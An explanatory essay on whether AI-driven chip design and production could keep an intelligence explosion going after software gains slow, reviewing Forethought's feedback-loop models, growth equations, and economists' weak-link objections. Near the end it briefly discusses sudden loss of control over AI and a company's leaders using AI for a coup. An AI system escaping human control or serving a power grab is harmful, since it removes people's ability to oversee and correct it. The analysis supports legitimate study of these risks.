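# Whether hardware feedback can sustain an intelligence explosion after software progress slows

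## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI system's abilities depend on the chips it trains and runs on and on its software, meaning its algorithms, training methods and data. Human researchers and engineers have done most of the work to improve both. If AI systems take over that work, each better system can help build the next, and progress could become self-reinforcing. Most writing on this possibility concerns software, because a company can use a better program almost immediately. AI can also improve chips and chip factories, but more slowly.

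Suppose that AI systems do all the research at the leading AI companies. For a while their discoveries come fast, and each generation speeds up the work on its successor. Then good ideas become scarce, and each further software gain takes more research than the last. But chips are still improving, and AI systems now do the design work for them too. Does AI progress then keep accelerating, or only continue?

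Nobody has reached that moment. Anthropic said that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Arguments about what comes later therefore rest on growth models and on the history of chips and algorithms.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original case for an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His definition does imply better machines, but not an explosion, because the next improvement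 may be three times as hard to find when the machine is only twice as good at finding it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also objects that ideas may get harder to find, and adds that a bottleneck in some part of the self-improvement loop could prevent an explosion too.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. This puts better algorithms and better chips on a common scale, so a better algorithm counts as if it were more chips.

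Say a company owns 1,000 chips, and its researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation. The 1,000 chips can now do what 2,000 would have done before, so effective compute has doubled without any new hardware. If the company then replaces its chips with 1,000 new ones that are three times as fast, it has the equivalent of 6,000 of the old chips running the old method. Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) add. A hundredfold gain from chips and a thousandfold gain from software raise effective compute by five OOMs.

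The scale hides a difference between two kinds of software gain. Some gains let a company run the same system more cheaply, and others let a system do what no earlier one could. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the line between them blurs, since a company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger system, which will tend to have new abilities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the difference matters more than that. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a celebrated AI scientist, which he finds implausible. In his own model, neither more copies nor greater ability can make up for a lack of the other. A company can use chips either to run more copies or to train a larger system.

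### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops by the work that AI takes over.

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers at AI companies. They improve algorithms, training methods and data, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems do the research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then make better chips, which yield better AI. In the chip-production loop, robots do the physical labour needed to make more chips. They mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories and the power supply.

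Hardware feedback consists of the chip-technology loop and the chip-production loop. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because progress in robotics has been slow. The delays get longer in the same order, from the few months it takes to train a new AI system to the years it takes to build a new chip factory.

### When a loop speeds up

Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next chips, so a feedback loop is unremarkable in itself. Its effect depends on how much output each round of input produces.

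Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example in which a process has accumulated 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. A tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as input, so input grows by 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, 1% growth takes 4 new units, so output must also have doubled, to 40, to maintain that rate. If output has risen to 80 instead, 8 units go back in and growth rises to 2%.

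The returns to research, or r, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The table extends the example to 800 units and adds a weaker loop with an r of 0.5.

| r | Output at 200, 400 and 800 units of input | Growth rate at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 28, 40 | 1%, 0.7%, 0.5% |
| 1 | 20, 40, 80 | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| 2 | 20, 80, 320 | 1%, 2%, 4% |

With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Each time the population doubled, food output more than doubled, because more people could farm more land and also thought of better ways to farm it.

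The value of r depends on what a researcher counts as input. Studies of innovation often count dollars, which pay for both equipment and people. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because an automated workforce supplies labour while the stock of chips stays fixed. They note that this gives a lower r than counting all inputs.

Loops can also run together. Forethought adds their r values and checks whether the total exceeds 1. The values can be added because effective compute is the product of the quantities the loops improve. If a doubling of research yields 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.5 of a doubling in chips, effective compute doubles 1.1 times.

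### The equation behind r

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out in this form:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
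- λ (lambda), which is at most 1 in Jones's model, captures duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress.
- β (beta) is the diminishing-returns parameter: the larger it is, the more sharply ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling. Automation changes this because L no longer stays fixed. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Putting C × A in place of L gives

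dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A is now raised to the power 1 + λ − β, which is the growth exponent. When this exponent is above 1, progress accelerates even if the number of chips stays fixed. That requires λ to be larger than β, or equivalently, r = λ/β to be above 1. In the simplest case, researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

So r and the growth exponent pass 1 together, but elsewhere they differ. With λ at 1, a β of 0.5 gives an r of 2 and a growth exponent of 1.5. A β of 2 gives an r of 0.5 and a growth exponent of 0, which means that technology rises by the same absolute amount every year. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the growth exponent, so its figures do not line up with Forethought's.)

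The answer depends a good deal on the equation's assumption that λ is constant, which means that doubling the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls it implausible to extend this assumption to the enormous workforces that automation would create, because people or machines can share out research only as far as it divides into separate useful tasks. The paper still says that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

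### What "sustain" could mean

Saying that hardware "sustains" AI progress can mean four things. The weakest is that effective compute keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. A stronger meaning is steady exponential growth, in which effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year. The third is accelerating growth, in which the factor itself rises, so each tenfold gain arrives sooner than the last. Forethought defines accelerating AI progress this way and gives the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as examples of the increments. The fourth is compression, in which AI makes several years' worth of progress in months.

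Acceleration and compression can occur separately. If automation made research ten times faster overnight and the pace then held steady, a year's worth of the old progress would take about five weeks, with no acceleration after the initial jump. Growth whose doubling time shrinks from ten years to nine and then to eight is accelerating, but too slow to call an explosion. The value of r concerns only acceleration. How fast progress becomes also depends on the starting speed and on the generation time, which is the time that one trip around the loop takes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes a claim about compression when it gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

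Authors also disagree about which of these to call an "intelligence explosion". Forethought applies the term loosely to AI progress that becomes very fast because of a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it much more strictly, for singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for when AI can speed up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

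A quantity can reach infinity in finite time if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' software example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months. They do not expect this to happen, because some problems can't be solved until others are and hardware can run only so fast. Ord adds that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time, as when the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially. The strict definition is therefore a poor test for a question about chips, because AI could fail it and still make decades' worth of progress in a year.

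### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Software progress might slow because returns diminish or because it has hit a ceiling, and hardware would have a very different role in each case. Once r has fallen below 1, research still produces improvements, but each takes more effort than the last, and growth slows without stopping. At a ceiling, no further improvement is possible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels are 50% efficient today, research can at most double their efficiency.

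Before a technology reaches its physical limits, r has to drop below 1. In that sense, accelerating growth is always the early part of an S-shaped curve, as Forethought says. But r can fall below 1 when the technology is still far from those limits, so a slowdown doesn't prove that they are near.

Suppose software's r has dropped to 0.6. Better chips still let more automated researchers work on software, and their work still yields some progress, so hardware has to contribute only a little more than 0.4 for overall progress to accelerate. If software has reached a ceiling, its r is zero, and hardware feedback needs an r above 1 on its own.

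### Growth from investment and growth from feedback

Computing power can also grow without help from AI. Eth and Davidson distinguish two ways this can happen. Developers can spend more on chips, or hardware researchers can find ways to get more computing power for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and spending can increase that stock whether or not AI helps design or build the chips.

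Growth at a constant rate does not produce acceleration, however fast it is. If the number of chips triples every year and software efficiency increases tenfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold every year. Its growth rate can rise only if the growth rate of chips or software efficiency rises.

Investment can still hold off a slowdown. In the Jones equation, if software's r is below 1 and outside investment keeps computing power growing at a steady rate, software's growth rate settles at r/(1 − r) times that of computing power. With r at 0.5, computing power that triples every year keeps software tripling too, for as long as the money lasts. (In Jones's account of economic history, a growing population plays the role that computing power plays here.) So progress that stays fast after software returns have diminished is not yet evidence of hardware feedback, because investors may be paying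 for the growth in computing power.

With hardware feedback, the growth rate of computing power depends on how good the AI is. Better AI designs better chips or builds factories faster, and the extra computing power leads to still better AI, so computing power can grow at an increasing rate.

The boundary is somewhat less clear when AI earns its developer revenue that buys more chips, because computing power then depends on AI's abilities even if AI has never helped design a chip. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Chips bought with AI's earnings are therefore part of a separate economic feedback loop, while spending that would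 have risen regardless of AI's abilities is not part of any loop.

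## The view that hardware takes over when software slows

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out this view in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the March 2025 Forethought paper that distinguishes the three loops. They argue that even if a software explosion fades early or never starts, an explosion could still come later, once AI also does the chip research or robots also build the factories. They call an explosion that combines software and chip research an "AI-technology" explosion, and one that combines all three loops a "full-stack" explosion. They think researchers have paid too little attention to both.

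### Why a weak software loop would not settle the matter

Part of the argument is that AI companies would automate their own work before chip research. An AI company knows its own workflows and can generate the data it needs to automate them. Chip research is harder to automate because the tasks vary more, much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world.

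Each round of software improvement also takes less time, so a company in a hurry would work on software first and move to hardware as the quick gains ran out. Even within hardware, it would start with new chip designs, which existing factories can often make right away, rather than wait for ASML to build and install better machines. Forethought thinks that software could drive the vast majority of progress at first, even if AI automated chip research at the same time. If so, a small contribution from hardware in that period would not show that the hardware loops were weak.

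The three also think that each hardware loop is stronger than the software loop. Forethought's companion note on acceleration estimates that r is around 1 for software, "comfortably above 1" for chip technology and "robustly above 1" for chip production. The chip-technology estimate comes from the history of semiconductor research, and the production estimate from the idea that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build.

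Hardware would not have to sustain the explosion alone, because the loops' r values add together. New chips also allow for software that suits them, and more and better factories allow for further advances in chip technology. Progress in a later loop can therefore restart an earlier one that has stalled.

Finally, they think physical limits leave room for about 11 OOMs of progress from hardware using energy captured on Earth. A loop that starts slowly needs this room to speed up. For example, with an r of just under 1.2, each doubling of effective compute takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and there is only one OOM of room, the doubling time falls to between eight and nine months before progress hits the limit. With 11 OOMs, it falls to about eight days, if nothing else limits it. Gaining all 11 OOMs takes just under ten years, with more than eight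 of those years spent on the first half of the OOMs.

### How likely they think acceleration is

Forethought gives a probability that progress would accelerate for each loop by itself and for two combinations.

| Work that AI has fully automated | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
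| All three | about 90% |

These probabilities are rough judgements, not model outputs. Forethought describes the companion note as rough research and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The probabilities also don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. Forethought says these obstacles make acceleration less likely, but doesn't say by how much.

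The table's figures need adjusting to show what happens if software falls short. Software that can accelerate progress by itself can also do so with help from hardware, so the 75% includes the 50%. The other 25 points are the cases in which software alone is too weak but adding chip technology is enough. So if software alone is too weak, Forethought's figures imply a 50% chance that adding chip technology is enough, and an 80% chance that adding both hardware loops is enough.

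Those chances are lower than 75% and 90% because a weak software loop is a bad sign for hardware too. Forethought points out that if extra intelligence does little for research, perhaps because research is mostly held up by something other than a lack of ideas, all three loops are weaker. If extra computing power yields little extra intelligence, both hardware loops are weaker. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be about 83%, which is already more than the 75% that Forethought gives to the two together.

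By the same reasoning, a software explosion that starts and then fades is a better sign for hardware feedback than one that never starts, because it would at least have shown that more AI researchers produce faster progress.

### Three ways it could go

Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, feedback from software alone, or from software and chip technology together, is not enough to accelerate progress. Progress accelerates only once robots also build the chips, and it starts at about the 2020 to 2024 pace because of the long delays. Eventually the doubling time falls to months or less. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The hardware feedback loops are already fast by the time software begins to level off, so progress does not noticeably slow.

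The bumpy scenario lies between these two. A rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude of progress, and later the hardware loops start somewhat slowly and then become extremely fast. Forethought estimates that the thousandfold software gain is equivalent to a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about three years of progress at the recent rate. After the software explosion, AI would therefore be a generation better than the systems that began it, while running on much the same chips.

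Software progress would then slow, but the burst would have left many more AI researchers available for chip research. Suppose a company could run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers when the burst began. If the whole thousandfold gain went into running more of them, it could run 10 million at the end. Many of them would have little left to find in software, so the company could put them to work on chips. Factories would still print their designs at the old speed. Forethought roughly estimates that printing as many new chips as already exist would take 12 months, though a company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

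People living through the slow period might think the explosion had ended. Forethought says there has been little strategic thinking about either the gradual or the bumpy scenario, in which AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and industrial expansion.

### Why software gains would shorten the delays

Forethought expects AI to shorten the current delays in the hardware loops. More or better AI workers can finish a given task sooner and look for faster ways to build a chip factory. The parts of each loop with the shortest delays are automated first, and the resulting progress is used to shorten the remaining delays.

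A feedback loop can also move faster than its slowest part. Basic materials science can take a very long time to affect chips, but Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress.

The bumpy and rapid scenarios therefore differ mainly in how far software gets before its progress slows. After three orders of magnitude of software progress, the hardware feedback loops still start slowly, while after six or more, AI has shortened the delays enough that there is no noticeable slowdown when hardware takes over. This is the least supported part of the argument, because Forethought does not estimate how many months a given software gain would cut from the time needed to build a factory, which determines how long the slow period lasts.

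### The older form of the idea

Early models of an intelligence explosion relied mainly on hardware. Ord describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which doesn't need any improvement in software. It starts from Moore's law, here meaning the regular doubling of computing speed. If AI systems do the research that keeps Moore's law going, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

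The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that such a model does not even require exponential improvement. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the second. If the second is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the design times are two years, six months, under three months and so on. Their total never exceeds about 3.3 years, however many generations there are. If the machines are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, the design times are two years, one year, eight months and six months, and the total grows without limit.

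Ord notes that these models leave out the increasing labour and capital that Moore's law has needed, the physical limits of chips, and the time it takes to produce a new generation, especially one that requires a new method. Solomonoff assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research, however advanced the technology is. In the Jones equation, that means a β of zero, or no diminishing returns.

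Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) replaced that assumption with evidence. According to Forethought, which bases its estimate for chip technology on the report, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has recently led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is well short of what Solomonoff assumed, but far above the threshold of 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore kept Solomonoff's loop but added diminishing returns, waiting times and a software loop that comes before it.

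### The argument since 2025

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise their 2026 growth model, in which AI takes over a share of the tasks in each part of the economy. They calibrate it with published estimates of the returns to research, which show much milder diminishing returns in hardware than in other sectors. In the model, automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough to produce explosive growth.

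That threshold is so low partly because, in the model, fast growth in automated tasks can make up for slow growth in tasks only people can do. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, but they find that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that when the feedback loops are only just strong enough, output may take many decades to explode.

In Davidson and colleagues' best-known result, a simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. This is a different case from the bumpy scenario. It shows how much a little automation elsewhere can add to a fully automated software sector, but not how hardware progress would fare after software progress slowed. Forethought's simulation of a software explosion doesn't show this either, because it holds computing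 power constant. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed separate software, hardware and data sectors among the possible extensions of their model.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the case for hardware more strongly, rating the evidence for the hardware loop as stronger than that for the software loop. In its example, a year of very fast software progress raises the number of AI workers from 10 million to 270 million. If the number of chips then doubles in a year, as it has been doing, the number of AI workers reaches 540 million. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would put large sums into chips, and AI companies would use their AI workers to speed up chip production.

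However, much of the evidence from 80,000 Hours concerns money. The leading AI companies have multiplied their computing power by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five, which suggests that each batch of chips brings in more than enough money to buy the next. That supports the economic feedback loop more directly than it supports hardware feedback.

The article also describes a split among people who think AI will transform the economy. Those who expect a fast takeoff, often from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, expect a software explosion to last 3 to 12 months before hardware takes over. Those who expect a slow one, typically economists, doubt that a software explosion is possible and expect chips, robots and general innovation to bring a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model is an example of the slow view. Under its default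 assumptions, the world economy doubles within five years after AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks, and after 15 years it is growing by 50% a year.

80,000 Hours thinks a software explosion is more likely than not, but it also considers a sequence that reverses Forethought's bumpy scenario quite likely. In this sequence, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power becomes harder to scale up, and the software loop starts only in the 2030s, when there are more robots for the improved AI to use.

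### What depends on the answer

Forethought thinks the kind of intelligence explosion affects who ends up with power. A software explosion needs only chips and algorithms that somebody already owns. Most of the chips and leading AI companies are in the United States, so the explosion would probably happen there. If it were large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead. The paper raises the possibility that the leaders of such a company could use its AI to carry out a coup.

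An intelligence explosion that also needed better chips would take longer to get going and would involve more countries. The semiconductor supply chain depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The owners of the AI would still control the explosion directly, but these firms would have leverage over it because AI progress would slow without them.

If the explosion needed mines, power stations and new factories as well, Forethought expects power to spread most widely. China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large role, because they have strong industry and might let companies build quickly. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democracies at this stage, since they may be able to make their populations save and invest more.

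The dangers might also differ. 80,000 Hours associates the fast view with a sudden loss of control over AI or a sudden concentration of power, and the slow view with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over time. The bumpy scenario could bring both kinds of danger. One company might gain a long lead during the software burst but then need chipmakers and industrial countries to progress further, which would give those suppliers and countries a chance to bargain with it.

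## The views that hardware will not carry an explosion

People reject Forethought's picture for different reasons. Some expect scarce inputs to hold growth down even when AI does most of the work. Others expect software to produce superhuman AI before hardware feedback has had time to matter. A third group expects explosive growth, but from automating the whole economy, of which chip research is a small part.

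### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of the models above, expects AI to speed up economic growth only slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the economy as a set of tasks that are complements, which means that plenty of one task can't make up for a lack of another. A company with brilliant chip designs and no machine to print them makes no chips. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" and combine the tasks like this:

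Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

Suppose that chip development consists of two tasks, design and physical testing, and that a company starts with 100 units of each.

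| Design | Testing | Output | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 74 | none |
| 200 | 100 | 93 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.8 | 34% |
| unlimited | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| 200 | 200 | 149 | 100% |

A company whose AI does ten times as much design work already has nearly all the benefit it can get from design. After that, only more testing helps. (The gain would be larger if the designers whom AI replaced could move to testing. The example leaves them idle.)

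Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the United States. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and unlimited productivity in all the tasks software now does would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited productivity in all work people could do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

These results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the same third of GDP would more than triple output, and if σ were 1, output would be infinite. The value of 0.3 comes from a review of studies on how easily machines replace labour, though some recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because they also reflect firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

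Their other evidence is that the share of private-business income that goes to computers fell from a peak of around 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Businesses bought vastly more computing, but its price fell so far that they spent a smaller share of their income on it. One would expect this if computing is a complement to other, scarcer things.

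To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Discoveries make machines better, and machines take over more tasks, including some research tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

Since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the slower run, AI continues this pattern. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.

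In the faster run, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, provided machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both runs eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

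The faster run is the best evidence against a quick explosion. Jones and Tonetti's measure of feedback strength works much like r, in that growth explodes when it is above 1. In this run it is about 2, but the explosion still takes forty years because machines must first take over almost all the tasks. Jones (2026) likewise says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. So hardware feedback could have an r well above 1 and still be too slow to compress years of progress into months.

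The exact dates are not very reliable. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. When they halve the resulting automation rate, the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

More importantly, the model describes GDP, and chips can improve very quickly in an economy that grows slowly. By the paper's figures, productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with 1.2% a year for all private business since 1950. Machines already do more than 85% of the computer industry's tasks. Weak links therefore constrain hardware feedback only if chip research and production contain tasks that AI can't speed up. The obvious candidates are physical experiments, factory construction, and the supply of ASML's lithography machines.

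Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Optimists usually reply that automation will come sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 for this reason, and cites a version of Jones's paper whose fastest case reaches 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found, as described above, that AI could overcome bottlenecks by taking over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept that this could work in principle, but say they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

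### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) starts from what AI companies report about their own research. He models the self-improvement loop with diminishing returns at every step and calibrates the model to current measurements. He tentatively estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

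One of the steps is turning AI activity into useful research. OpenAI's use of tokens, the units of text that its models process, rose 124-fold per researcher, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship followed a power law, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. However, experiments need chips as well as ideas. If OpenAI's researchers had more ideas than they had chips to test them on, the small rise in experiments was due more to scarce hardware than to weak AI, and better chips would help.

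Another step is the handover of research from people to AI. Without help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on coding benchmarks, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours. He concedes that the tasks aren't the same, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain it.

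AI progress is also getting more expensive. Naam cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, because each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

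Naam's estimate in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* can't show that hardware feedback is too weak to sustain an explosion. The shortfall he describes is in the measured software loop, and he says that hardware, investment and economic growth have feedback loops of their own. If his measure worked like r, software's r would be 0.1 to 0.2, and hardware would have to supply the remaining 0.8 to 0.9. Forethought puts each hardware loop above that on its own.

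A different argument in the follow-up applies better to chips. Naam finds that larger teams of AI agents working in parallel do more work but make surprisingly little progress on harder problems. In his clearest evidence, each tenfold increase in agents produces at most the same gain as the previous one, and often a smaller gain.

By his account, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 in the Jones equation, but Jones's own model allows at most 1.

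Forethought's bumpy scenario relies on a huge workforce of AI researchers turning to chip research after the software burst. If 10 million of them solve few problems that 10,000 could not, the burst speeds up hardware progress much less than it does in the scenario. Naam admits that his evidence for such diminishing returns is thin. It comes from experiments with software agents rather than chip research, and he has to extrapolate a long way to reach millions of agents.

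The main evidence against Naam came out after his September post. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, studied Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, according to Noahpinion.

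Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out one explanation, that the computing power used for training had started growing faster. Even if the pace doubled, that wouldn't settle the dispute with Naam, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research.

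In a more fundamental reply, also quoted by Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If he is right, measurements from when AI still needed frequent help are a poor guide to what follows. But his argument is weaker for chips, because a chip design eventually has to pass tests in a factory.

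### Software settles the matter first

Someone can think that hardware feedback is strong but will arrive too late to matter. If the software loop is enough by itself, AI could surpass people on existing chips, and better factories would come afterwards.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for a similar reason. They accept that hardware advances could also drive an explosion, but note that AI is quickly getting better at AI research and that better hardware, unlike better software, typically depends on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". Ord finds that singular growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, which also favours the loop with the shortest delays.

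Their software example shows how large the gap could be. They take estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from a study of three fields of AI research, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. At the doubling times given earlier, software efficiency would have doubled eight times by then, increasing more than 250-fold. Over the same period, the stock of chips would increase only about fivefold at its recent rate of growth. Most of those chips would come from factories that companies had built or begun before the explosion started.

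Even superhuman AI might not speed up hardware progress much. Chan and colleagues say that generally superhuman systems may not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains and regulators must be satisfied. That would leave a long gap between the software explosion and any acceleration from hardware, during which the AI's owners would already have systems far more capable than people.

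Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, goes further and doubts that an explosion of any kind matters as much as people think. He argues that at the present steady rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Hardware feedback would then come too late even without a software explosion. But his argument depends on that rate continuing, and companies have sustained it partly by buying many more chips. If software slowed and investors stopped paying for that growth in chips, hardware feedback could determine whether AI reached the superhuman level soon or much later.

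The software-first view depends on the software loop, which Forethought gives only about a 50% chance of accelerating progress by itself. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the case for that loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that software can't explode by itself if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they do. If they do, software research would be short of chips, and hardware would matter from the start.

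A software explosion could also stop too early to be decisive, as in the bumpy scenario, where AI gains only about one generation. The resulting systems would be formidable, but they could still be far less capable than the best AI that better hardware would allow. So the software-first view depends on a software explosion being large as well as fast.

### Growth from the whole economy

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the start-up Mechanize, have a different objection. They accept that AI could bring explosive growth but doubt that automated research would be its main source.

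Erdil and Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that once AI can do all of a researcher's job, companies would gain more by using it throughout the economy than by concentrating it in laboratories. Research is a small part of the economy. It also requires many different abilities, so they expect that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do many other jobs too. Chip research is an even smaller part of the economy. Computers of all kinds earn only about 3% of private-business income in Jones and Tonetti's figures, and chip design is only part of a computer's cost.

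Growth can accelerate on this route because machines help to produce more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output and that a twentieth of its machines wear out each year. If machines did all the work, and $100 worth of them produced $40 of output a year, $8 of that would pay for new machines. Replacing worn-out ones would take $5 of the $8, so the stock of machines, and output with it, would grow by 3% a year. If better technology raised the $40 to $80, growth would rise to 11%, and at $160 it would reach 27%. The improvement could come from better chips, better mining robots or cheaper power stations.

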